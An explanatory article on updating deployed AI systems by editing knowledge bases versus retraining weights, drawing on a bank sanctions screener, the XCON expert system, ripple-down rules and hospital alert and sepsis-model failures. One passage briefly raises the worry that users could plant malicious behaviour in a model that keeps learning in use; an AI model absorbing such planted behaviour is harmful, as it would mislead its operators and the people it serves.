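# Updating a deployed AI model by editing its knowledge base or by retraining it

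## Two ways to update a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that people or other software already rely on, for instance to answer customers or screen payments. The world changes after the model's release, so a model that was right in March may be wrong by June. Its operators can update it by editing explicit material that the system consults when it runs, such as a list of names or a set of written rules. They can also retrain the model, usually on central servers, and distribute the new version. Editing is usually faster and easier to check, while retraining can teach the model things that nobody knows how to write down. How far editing can replace retraining depends on the technology and on the kinds of change that occur.

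### Weights, knowledge bases and retrieval

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network turns its input into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a result, such as a score or the next word of a text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They start out random and are adjusted during training. A program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A weight w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as w changes, and η is a small step size. Much of the dispute about updating arises because one example can shift nearly every weight in the network, and no single weight holds what the network learned from the example.

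After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed, or "frozen". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that this is easy to forget because chatbots appear to remember their users. They appear to do so because the software keeps notes about the user in a separate database, which the model reads when needed. Such a database is a knowledge base, which is explicit material outside the weights that a system consults when it runs. Some knowledge bases consist of rules or documents. Others are knowledge graphs, which store items and the named relations between them ("company A owns company B"). Language models usually consult a knowledge base through retrieval, in which a search program finds the entries relevant to a request and places them in the model's input before it answers.

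The output of such a system depends on the request, the retrieved entries and the weights. Editing the knowledge base changes the entries, while retraining changes the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which describes an agent that keeps its experience in an external library of skills, points out that a frozen model can therefore adapt only through its input.

### One edit and one round of retraining

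A hypothetical bank runs a sanctions screener, a program that stops payments to people and companies that a government has forbidden the bank to deal with. One part of the screener checks the names in each payment against a database of sanctioned parties. The other part is a neural network that scores each payment for signs that someone is concealing a sanctioned party's involvement.

When the government adds a shipping company to its sanctions list, an analyst at the bank adds a row to the database with the company's name, known aliases and registration number, along with the government notice, the date and the analyst's initials. A colleague checks the row. They run a test payment to the company, which the screener should stop, and one to a firm with a similar name, which it should let through. Then they publish the row, and it applies to the next payment that arrives, without any change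 to the network's weights. If the government later delists the company, someone deletes the row and the screener stops checking for it.

By summer the shipping company has got round the list by routing money through newly founded trading firms, each of which pays a slightly inflated invoice for machine parts. No listed name appears. An analyst could write a rule against young firms that buy machine parts, but it would block many honest businesses and would fail as soon as the invoices were for textiles instead. An investigator would recognise the scheme from its combination of amounts, timing and counterparties, but would struggle to put that combination into words. Detecting it is a task for the network, which takes four steps to update.

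The bank, or the vendor that supplies the screener, first collects data: several hundred payments that investigators have traced to the scheme, a large sample of innocent ones, and examples of older disguises. It includes the older examples because training on new material alone can erase earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It then trains the model on central servers, normally starting from the existing weights. Next, the team tests the new version on payments kept out of the training data, checking for old disguises and false alarms as well as the new scheme. Finally, it ships the new weights to the bank's machines and keeps the old file in case of trouble. Restoring the old file undoes the whole round of training, and the team has no way to remove one lesson while keeping the rest.

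Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, gives an example of what this costs. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, built a specialised language model on top of an openly available one. It first tried light fine-tuning (further training on a small, targeted set of examples), which improved the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse. It then continued the model's original training on a mixture of 200 billion tokens (word fragments), followed by several further stages. The core team was about 30 scientists and engineers. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the company's technology chief put the whole two-year effort at roughly $40 million. That computing was about one per cent of the total, and most of the rest went on people and infrastructure. Thomson Reuters was building a model rather than refreshing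 one, so a bank's routine retraining should cost far less, but the bank would still have to choose data and check that gains in one area had not caused losses in another.

Shipping a new model takes extra work, because other software comes to depend on how the old one behaves. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports a survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 13% said it was close to a change of settings. Most of these companies were presumably moving to a different model altogether, which is a bigger change than moving to a retrained version of the same one.

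### The case for editing

Advocates of editing argue that a person can read a row in the knowledge base, see who wrote it and when it was added, and delete it. A new row takes effect at once and doesn't change the model's weights. They say these properties make updates easy to audit, because a reviewer can establish what changed, who changed it and what effect it had, and can reverse the change.

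Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic, have made the most general form of this argument. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists weaknesses of purely neural systems, several of which concern updating: expert knowledge is hard to insert into a network, the network's workings are opaque, and it performs badly when conditions differ from its training data. The paper says the usual remedy for this last weakness, continuous retraining, is often expensive and not a general solution. It also reports that a network may violate a constraint written into its training objective. That seems a good reason to keep a rule that must hold, such as "never pay a listed party", outside the weights, where ordinary software can enforce it. Belle and Marcus do not think explicit knowledge is enough by itself, and they say a purely expert-driven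 approach is unlikely to cope with data such as images.

Carmakers' suppliers make a similar case for adding a layer of traffic law to a neural driving system. *A Complement to Machine Learning* (Larkin, 2026) presents the view of two companies developing such a layer. They say that it checks each manoeuvre the network proposes against the law, and that engineers can trace unexpected behaviour to the rule involved. The companies have a product to sell, and Larkin gives no measurements. Even with the trace, engineers cannot tell why the network proposed a lane change, only why the rule layer allowed or blocked it.

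For language models, the hope is that most updating can be done through good notes. After finishing a task, a model writes down what a newcomer would need to know, and it reads the notes next time. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested a version of this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four attempts at each. The comparison system could search some 700 policy documents. The memory system could also write one rule after each conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that", and look up its rules later, with no change to the model's weights. With no feedback beyond whether it had succeeded, an open-weight model from Mistral using the memory system reached 1.6 times the success rate of the comparison system. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it reached 2.6 times that rate and solved 22 of the 84 tasks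 that the comparison system never solved. With the same corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

These gains are large, but they need some discounting because Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, each model repeated the same tasks, so a stored correction was close to being the answer. The result shows that a frozen model can stop repeating a mistake, which is very valuable in a bank, but it is weaker evidence that the model improves at tasks it has not seen. Anyone could read the rules, but no human checked them in this set-up.

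Each model also did better when it read the rules the other had written, by 22.4 percentage points for Mistral's model and 6.6 for Claude, which supports editing more than the headline figures do. A knowledge base can therefore be reused with a later model, whereas an adjustment to one network's weights generally has to be redone for the next. If developers release a better model every few months and give it the last one's notes, learning in the weights during deployment may matter less. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In the same article, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually.

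### The case for learning in the weights

The opposing argument is that some abilities cannot be taught through written notes. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, imagines teaching the saxophone this way. One student makes a single attempt, fails and is sent away. The teacher writes up what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes become, no student will play well, because playing depends on physical adjustments learned through practice. Patel thinks much office work is like this, and that a model with frozen weights is always in the next student's position, with notes but no practice. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeats the example and concludes that AI systems will not do whole jobs as well as people while they have to rely on written notes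 from session to session.

The saxophone analogy is good, but it proves less than it seems to. The students have never touched a saxophone, whereas a language model already has a vast range of skills in its weights, and a short note may be enough to elicit the right one. Patel observes that models pick up his taste within a session, after he rewrites a paragraph or two for them, and lose it when the session ends. This suggests that the input can carry a good deal of tacit knowledge, at least as examples, and that much of the loss comes from summarizing.

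The argument is stronger where the model lacks the underlying skill. C3 AI, a software company in Lorica's survey, has an in-house programming system that does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models could read the documentation but passed only 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised the best models to about 60%, but responses took about two minutes. The screener's network has the same problem with the machine-parts scheme. The bank can store a description of the scheme, but the description is of little use to a network that cannot pick out the pattern.

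Another argument for updating the weights is that a frozen model has to use computation to reread its notes at every request. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes writing this material into the weights while the system is running. A small auxiliary network would turn incoming facts and corrections into a compact adjustment to the main network, and keep revising it during the session. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) goes further by having a language model edit its own weights. In a separate test, the model repairs a damaged copy of itself.

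Predictions differ on how soon such methods will reach ordinary products. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that continual learning (learning from a sequence of new data while keeping what came before) might be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Patel gave even odds that AI will learn on the job as humans do by 2032. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that one much-praised Google design probably just forgets a little less. So far, research has advanced faster than products. With 2026 nearly over, work by Tablan and colleagues in July and Hernández-Lobato in September still treats frozen weights as the normal condition of a deployed model.

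If a model's weights begin to change in use, the model becomes harder to check, because developers normally test a model before release and rely on the released model being the one they tested. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, warns that many methods of evaluation and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) assume a single static model. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests monthly or quarterly inspections in place of one check before release, and asks how a developer would stop users from planting malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all of them. These worries are serious, but they also apply to editing, since a frozen model that reads 500 new rules is no longer the system that passed the test. Unlike changes to weights, however, the 500 rules are something a reviewer can list.

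### Combining the two

A third group favors combining the two methods. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that each method fails alone. Frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting and instability. A frozen model with an external memory cannot adapt to a fundamental shift in its data, and the memory either grows without limit or must be compressed, which may discard something important. They propose a core model with a long-term memory beside it. During use, the system stores new experience in the memory and retrieves it when relevant, so it can adapt at once. Periodically, when not in use, the system replays the stored experience to train the core model on the general lessons, then tidies the memory. Their proposal is a design and a call for research, and they describe building such systems at scale as a largely open problem.

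Companies already use a simpler version of this. Lorica thinks his cases show that retrieval suits information that changes often or is too large to store in the model's weights, while further training suits behaviour and deep knowledge of a field. For the screener, this would mean adding a new row on the day of the listing and retraining the network every few months.

However, the replay step can move an entry into the network's weights, where an analyst can't delete it. Suppose the bank trained its network on past alerts, and the network came to associate the shipping company's name with danger. If the government delists the company and an analyst deletes its row, the network may still stop the company's payments. It therefore seems sensible to keep anything that someone may later have to withdraw in the knowledge base, and to train the network on patterns with the names removed.

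### Drift, and how to compare updates

Data drift is change over time in the facts or inputs that a deployed system meets. The new listing and the machine-parts scheme are both examples, and they are the reason for updating the system. Behavioural drift is unintended change over time in what a system does, caused by its own updates. For example, each round of retraining might make the screener slightly more likely to stop small firms' payments, until it stops a third of them, even if nothing about small firms has changed. Edits can also cause behavioural drift, such as when a new rule conflicts with an old one. An update that corrects for data drift may cause behavioural drift, and a test that covers only the new cases will not detect it.

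Three questions make it possible to compare systems as different as a rule-based program of the 1980s and a language model of 2026. Which changes did the update handle, and which needed another remedy? How much of the update could a reviewer see afterwards, and how much could they undo? What had accumulated after many updates? The last question is the easiest to neglect, since one row or one round of training rarely does much harm. After ten years, the bank may have a list full of entries that were right when someone wrote them but no longer are, and a network whose behaviour is the combined result of forty rounds of training whose separate effects nobody can identify.

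## A decade of rule edits in the XCON expert system

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a large American computer maker, used a program called XCON from January 1980 to check and complete customers' orders. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies explicit knowledge gathered from human specialists to a narrow task. When it made a mistake, or when Digital launched a product, someone edited its knowledge base. XCON is close to a pure test of updating by editing because it had no weights to retrain.

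Digital let customers choose their components individually, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to work out which parts were missing from an order and where each part would go. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that three earlier attempts to automate this work had failed, partly because conventional code made the knowledge hard to understand and change. In 1978 Digital began working with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose group wrote a program called R1. R1 took an order, typically of about 90 components, added any missing parts, and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

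### How a rule fires

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a program with two stores of permanent knowledge. A database had a row for each of 420 components, listing about eight properties, such as voltage or number of ports. A set of if-then rules described how components fit together. While working on an order, the program also kept a working memory, which started empty and filled with descriptions of the parts ordered and what it had assembled so far.

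On each cycle, the program found the rules whose conditions all held in working memory, chose one and carried out its actions. Those actions changed working memory, so different rules matched on the next cycle. The program averaged 1,056 rule firings per order on 20 sample orders.

One real XCON rule, roughly paraphrased, applies when the current subtask is to assign a power supply, a module (a unit attached to the machine's main internal connection) sits at a recorded position in a cabinet, the cabinet has room for a power supply for that position, and a power supply is available. The rule puts the power supply in that space. A more specialized rule applies when the module is also an adaptor for peripheral devices and a particular voltage regulator is available, and it installs the regulator along with the power supply. When both rules match, XCON fires the specialized one because it draws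 on more of the facts in working memory. An engineer could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule without changing the ordinary one.

Each rule also named its subtask and could fire only during that subtask, which limited the effects of a bad edit. The 1980 version had 772 rules, with about eight in a typical subtask.

### Accuracy and savings

In late 1979 Digital gave XCON 50 real orders, and six experts spent an hour or more checking each result. They found 12 mistakes, all of which McDermott could fix easily. The experts rejected nine of the next 300 or so configurations, so about 97% were acceptable.

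XCON did less well in wider use. McDermott's 1981 history of the project, *The Formative Years*, reports that staff at Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and confusion by the person reporting. If each of these orders had one problem, about 16% of all orders exposed a fault in the rules and another 8% a fault in the database. McDermott attributes the problems to XCON having met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. His figures from the 20 sample orders support this. About a third of the rules never fired on any of them, so an engineer could have broken one of those rules and rerun all 20 orders without seeing anything wrong.

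By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, XCON configured over 97% of the orders received for VAX-11 machines, though this figure doesn't measure how many it configured correctly. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short secondary account, gives an accuracy of 95–98% and a total of 80,000 orders processed by 1986. It also gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year, which is best treated as a rough figure. Bobrow and colleagues give no amount, but they explain how XCON saved money. Customers paid once their machines were working, so a missing part could delay payment. Development took more than 50 person-years, and Bobrow and colleagues describe the cost of maintenance as high but well worth paying.

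### From 250 rules to 6,200

Digital never stopped editing XCON's rules. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, reports 2,500 rules in 1984, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 three years later.

| Date | Rules | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
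| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for the 50-order trial | McDermott |
| June 1980 | about 500 | After a complete rewrite | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and corrections added | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 systems made in the US | Polit |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | The more complicated PDP-11 family as well | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of growth | Soloway and colleagues |

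The overall trend is clear enough, but the jump between 1986 and 1987 looks too large for one year, and the figure of 3,500 may well have been out of date when it appeared.

Much of the growth had little to do with new products. Of the 2,500 added rules that Bobrow and colleagues classify, about half refined knowledge XCON already had in some form, 35% dealt with new types of machine, and 15% extended the job itself, for instance to laying out cables. McDermott had expected the experts to tell him most of what mattered at the start, and they assured him that they had. But when they saw the program's output, they asked how it could possibly have done that. The conditions missing from its rules usually seemed obvious once someone pointed them out. McDermott would find the offending rule, copy it and add a condition to the copy, so one rule became two.

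Adding rules worked even for large changes. Plant staff complained that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, when they needed a plan for assembling the parts they had. Getting XCON to produce a second plan for such orders took about 50 new rules and less than a month of one person's work. Another 100 or so rules let XCON follow special instructions from large customers. McDermott says both additions left the existing rules virtually unchanged.

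Editing individual rules did not solve every problem. By August 1980 an average order took about 15 minutes of processor time, and no rule edit could bring that below the two minutes Digital wanted, so programmers had to rewrite the software that ran the rules. The rules had also become untidy. When a new version of the rule language arrived in 1980, McDermott's group could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they chose to spend four person-months reimplementing the program. They found redundant rules, clumsy methods, and groups of rules that a single general rule could replace. The new version did more than the old one with about 500 rules instead of 750. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to leave a knowledge base convoluted, and he expected XCON to need rewriting again. Such a rewrite is somewhat like retraining a network from scratch, in that it replaces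 a long series of patches with one version built from everything learned so far.

By 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, which is 3,100 changed rules a year, or around 12 every working day. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, a 1993 paper by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues on a similar system at AT&T, cites a Digital estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge changed each year, so 3,100 is towards the upper end.

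A reviewer could inspect any rule or edit in XCON, but needed specialist training to read it. McDermott admits that a rule in the original language looked only remotely like its English equivalent, and that people who did not know the language needed a human translator. New maintainers took about three months to become proficient. Polit describes Digital's later training programme, a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

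### How correct edits combine into a fault

A knowledge base of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules. As the number of rules grew roughly eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, the number of pairs grew 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19.2 million. If 3,100 of the 6,200 rules change in a year and the total stays the same, about 14.4 million pairs, or three quarters, contain at least one changed rule.

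Most of those pairs of rules can never cause trouble. In the 1980 version, eight rules in a subtask made 28 pairs, so 84 subtasks made about 2,400 pairs that could compete directly. McDermott reports that harmful side effects were rare at that stage and usually stayed within one subtask. But rules in different subtasks can still affect one another through working memory. For example, a rule that fills a cabinet early removes an option for a later rule. So 19 million is the maximum number of pairs that could interact, and it is hard for the engineer to know which ones are safe to ignore.

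A simplified example, with invented rules, shows how correct edits can together cause a fault. One rule puts any disk drive in the first cabinet with space. Technicians then discover that drive D overheats in ordinary cabinets, so an engineer adds a patch that allows D only in cabinet C, which has an extra fan. A year later Digital withdraws cabinet C, and another engineer adds a patch that forbids its use. When an order includes drive D, the first patch excludes every cabinet except C and the second excludes C, so the system cannot place the drive.

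A colleague who reviewed either patch alone would have approved it. Comparing the two patches might not have helped either, because "D goes only in C" and "never use C" are consistent. Together they mean that nobody can install drive D, which conflicts only with a third requirement, that every component on an order must go somewhere. Checking every set of three rules among 6,200 would mean checking about 40 billion sets.

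The early version of XCON would probably not have stopped at this point. When no other rule in a subtask matched, it closed the subtask and moved on. Its printout did list components that it had left out, so an attentive editor could have noticed the missing drive, but would still have had to find the two patches responsible. The right repair depends on why the overheating patch was there. If the drive really does overheat, it needs another cabinet with a fan. If the engineer had merely wanted to use up a stock of C cabinets, the patch can go. The rule gives the instruction without the reason. (Rules can also fail with no edit at all, when something around them changes, as hospitals have found.)

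### RIME

Soloway and colleagues describe XCON's performance in 1987 as satisfactory, but they say the system was becoming harder to change. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call maintenance a nightmare. They attribute much of the trouble to the functions of rules usually not being well specified. In 1980, configuration rules already had between seven and eight conditions on average. Some conditions described the machine while others controlled when the rule fired, and a newcomer could not easily tell them apart.

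Digital responded with a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"). It divided the task into separate areas and, within each, gave every rule a declared role in a fixed sequence: proposing possible next steps, eliminating unsuitable ones, choosing among those left, or carrying out the choice. According to Wright and colleagues, Digital also grouped rules into modules so that maintainers could specialize, because the product knowledge had become too complex for one person.

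In the example of drive D, both patches would be elimination rules for the same decision, so an engineer adding the withdrawal patch would have a good chance of seeing the overheating patch beside it. RIME would make the conflict easier to spot, but a person would still have to notice it.

The 1987 assessment compared how easy the two versions would be to maintain. Digital was still writing XCON-in-RIME, so Soloway and colleagues could evaluate only its potential. XCON had become difficult to maintain over seven years of edits, and nobody could yet know how the new version would fare after seven years of similar edits. Digital stayed with the approach. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, look back on a decade in which the company had built a core of configuration systems.

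### Recording the reasons

RIME made the purpose of each rule clearer. Another line of research tried to record the reasons for each of a program's conclusions, so that the program could withdraw a conclusion when its reasons no longer held. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) explains that the simplest kind of expert system does not need this, because it assumes static, reliable input data.

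Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that attaches a justification to each of its beliefs, listing other beliefs it must hold and beliefs it must not hold. The program could believe "drive D goes in cabinet C" because D overheats in ordinary cabinets and C has an extra fan, so long as it does not also believe that Digital has withdrawn C. When an engineer enters the withdrawal, the program drops the conclusion and everything that depended on it. If a contradiction remains, the program follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind it. The engineer then sees the overheating problem and the withdrawal together. This only works if someone has recorded the overheating problem, and with 12 rules changing every working day, engineers would have to write many such justifications carefully.

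Wright and colleagues applied these ideas in a configurator for AT&T's telephone equipment, some of which changed almost as fast as Digital's products. One type of shelf has seven slots, which two kinds of circuit pack must share. If a customer asks for six of one and two of the other, the program detects the contradiction. It also records dependencies, so a user can retract one choice without losing the rest. To keep such checks fast, the designers used a restricted language that has no "not" and no true "or". They say this caused no major problems for their products, though that may not hold in other fields.

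After detecting a conflict, one must still decide what to give up. In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational choice should satisfy. They represent a body of beliefs as a set K that contains all its logical consequences. To accept a new statement p, one removes just enough from K that it no longer implies the negation of p, then adds p. In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where * stands for revision, ÷ for removal and + for addition. The result must contain p, and it must be consistent unless p contradicts itself. If p is consistent with K, the revision must keep everything in K.

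For the removal step, their method finds the largest parts of K that do not imply the opposite of p, selects the preferred ones, and keeps what those have in common. Suppose K contained only "drive D must have a place" and "D may go only in C", and the new statement is that C is unavailable. Either old statement can stay, but not both. Digital would have to find the drive another cabinet if it kept the first, or stop selling the drive if it kept the second. With no preference between them, the method gives up both. The method identifies the options precisely, but somebody who knows about disk drives still has to choose between them. The theory also always accepts the newest statement, which is risky because that statement could be a typing error.

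### Patches tied to cases

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney, who had maintained an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, noticed much the same thing as McDermott. Experts are poor at listing general rules in advance but good at explaining why one case differs from another. The group developed a more practical method, called ripple-down rules, in which experts only have to explain these differences.

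When the system gives a wrong answer, the expert leaves the faulty rule in place and attaches an exception to it. The system stores the case that prompted each rule. Before it accepts a new exception, it shows the expert the stored case for the rule being corrected, and the expert must pick a feature that the new case has and the stored case lacks, so that the exception cannot change the answer to the stored case. For example, Rule 1 might come with a stored order in which an ordinary drive went into cabinet A. If the expert attaches the exception "if the drive is D, use cabinet C", the system still puts the ordinary drive in cabinet A.

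The best evidence comes from pathology laboratories, which use such systems to add interpretive comments to test results. PEIRS, an early system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, grew to around 2,000 rules, which a pathologist added without a programmer. *Experience with ripple-down rules* (Compton et al., 2006) reports on a laboratory that added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while its system interpreted six million cases. That is about 6,600 rules a year, more than twice the number changed annually in XCON, and the pathologists wrote them alongside their normal duties.

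These numbers are impressive, but they mainly show that experts can keep adding rules with little effort. Some of Compton's co-authors worked for the company that sold the software, and the laboratory spread its rules over several knowledge bases, so the comparison with XCON is loose. The laboratory's task was also easier in one important respect, because a comment on one patient's blood test has no effect on the next patient's, whereas each part XCON placed took up space that a later part might need. Researchers have extended the method to configuration, but the laboratory results are weak evidence of how well it would work there.

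The method also protects old answers that have become wrong. After Digital withdraws cabinet C, for example, the stored order that put drive D there is out of date, and an expert who relies on the check has to recognize this to avoid preserving its answer. Because corrections only add exceptions, the obsolete rule also stays in the knowledge base.

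## Hospital alert rules and retrained medical software

Hospitals use both ways of updating. Their electronic record systems contain alerts, if-then rules that remind a doctor to order a test or warn against a drug, and hospital staff update these by editing them. Many hospitals also use trained models to estimate a patient's risk of some condition, and updating those usually means retraining them. The alerts and the models work from the same patients' records, so their failures are easier to compare than those of XCON and a modern neural network.

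### Four broken alerts at one hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four alerts that went wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own record system, so the researchers could read the source code and interview the developers. To estimate the size of each failure, they fitted a simple model to the daily number of alerts before and after it:

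expected alerts on day t = a + b·t + c·w

Here b·t allows for growth over time, and w is 1 at weekends, when fewer alerts fire, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the expected and actual totals during the failure gives the number of missing or surplus alerts.

The first case concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that commonly impairs the thyroid. An alert suggested a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert rule, which still checked for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records and still triggered the alert. New patients had the new code and did not trigger it, but this had no visible effect for a year because the alert only applied after a year on the drug.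 The number of alerts then fell slowly as old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started.

In February 2013, one of the researchers happened to use this alert in a demonstration, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed it the next day. During the failure, the alert had fired 23,519 times, 29% fewer than the expected 33,293.

The team then plotted the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. Massachusetts law requires lead tests for two-year-olds, but the alert for these tests had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the child's gender and smoking status to the rule without entering any values to match. The system treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer meant to edit a different rule.

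The other two failures produced too many alerts. After a software upgrade, the system's recommendations for a healthy two-month-old boy included a mammogram and a cholesterol test. The last failure involved an alert meant to suggest a class of drugs that includes aspirin to heart patients who were not taking one. The alert relied on a separate service to identify the drugs in the class. When a server restarted, the service began reporting that the class was empty, and the alert fired for patients who were already taking aspirin.

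| Alert | What changed | Did anyone edit the rule? | Estimated effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for amiodarone patients | The drug's code | No | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months |
| Lead test at age two | Two extra conditions | Yes, apparently by accident | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | The record software | No | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days |
| Aspirin-type drugs for heart patients | A drug classification service | No | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days |

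These are counts of alerts, not patients. The same alert can fire several times for one child in a single visit, and some doctors will have ordered the test without a reminder. Wright and colleagues did not try to measure harm to patients.

### Why readable rules failed silently

A doctor who reviewed the amiodarone rule in 2012 would have found its medical content correct. The fault was in a separate table that linked numbers to drugs, and the people who changed that table had not written the rules. An alert's behavior depends on the text of the rule, the codes the rule refers to, the software that runs it and the patient's record, and reading the rule covers only the first of these. In three of the four cases the text had not changed. The exception was the lead rule. Anyone who opened it would probably have spotted the smoking condition for two-year-olds, but nobody had a reason to open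 it.

Two of the failures came from attempts to make maintenance easier. As part of the upgrade, programmers tidied the code that processes reminders and did not expect this to change anything. The aspirin rule referred to a class of drugs so that nobody would need to edit it each time a drug joined the class. This removed one source of outdated entries but made the rule depend on another system. It was probably still a good choice, since the service failed for 19 days and a list that staff kept by hand could have been wrong for years.

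The two failures that suppressed alerts lasted more than two years each, while those that produced spurious alerts lasted days or weeks. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but the difference very likely arises because doctors complain about alerts that make no sense and rarely notice when an alert fails to appear.

The lead alert also shows that an edit to a rule is easy to trace only if the log works and people use it. The hospital required engineers to record every edit, with the reason, in a separate database, but the database contained no entry for this rule since 2006. The record system also kept an automatic log that few people knew about, but a software fault prevented the researchers from using it to reconstruct the order or dates of the edits. They had to restore backup tapes from a month before and a month after the failure and compare the two versions.

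### How common such failures are, and how to catch them

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for a hospital's computer systems, and 29 replied. Of these, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 experienced them at least once a year. Software upgrades and changes to codes or data fields were the most common causes, with 18 mentions each. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the officers, while only nine officers had found any through routine testing. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample is small, and officers who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, but they could only count the malfunctions they knew about.

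Later research suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, and identified moving rules between computing environments as another cause. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. Rules often refer to lists of routes, and a common error was to include routes that do not carry the drug into the bloodstream. With such a list, a warning meant for tablets might also fire for a skin cream.

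*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists reasons why alerts that interrupt a doctor's work malfunction. They include new clinical recommendations, changes in hospital policy, and conflicts between alerts with the same trigger, a problem also seen in XCON.

Wright and colleagues recommend testing all rules after any change, telling rule writers when codes change, and monitoring how often each alert fires. Monitoring would have caught the lead alert's failure quickly, since about 208 alerts a day disappeared. It would have worked much less well for the amiodarone alert, which showed no change for a year and then declined gradually.

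A test patient with an up-to-date record would have been better. If staff had created the patient in 2008 and reused the same record for every test, the record would have contained code 40, and the broken rule would have passed each time. A hospital therefore needs to update its test cases as well as its rules.

### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical record software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital switched this model off in April 2020 because it was raising false alerts. They attribute the problem to a change in the patients,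 as Covid-19 had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 patients have a fever and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. A model trained on such patients gives each one a 20% risk. If it alerts above 10%, it raises 100 alerts, 80 of them false. Then 200 Covid patients with fevers arrive, none of whom has bacterial sepsis. The true risk for a feverish patient is now 20 in 300, or about 7%, but the model's weights have not changed, so it still gives each patient a 20% risk. It raises 300 alerts, 280 of them false.

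*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that predict death after surgery, describes two kinds of drift that degrade such models. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of patients, where x is what the record contains. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of the condition given the same record, where y is whether the patient has the condition. The example contains both, since more patients have fevers and a fever is weaker evidence of sepsis. Concept drift is usually more serious because the relationship the model learned no longer holds.

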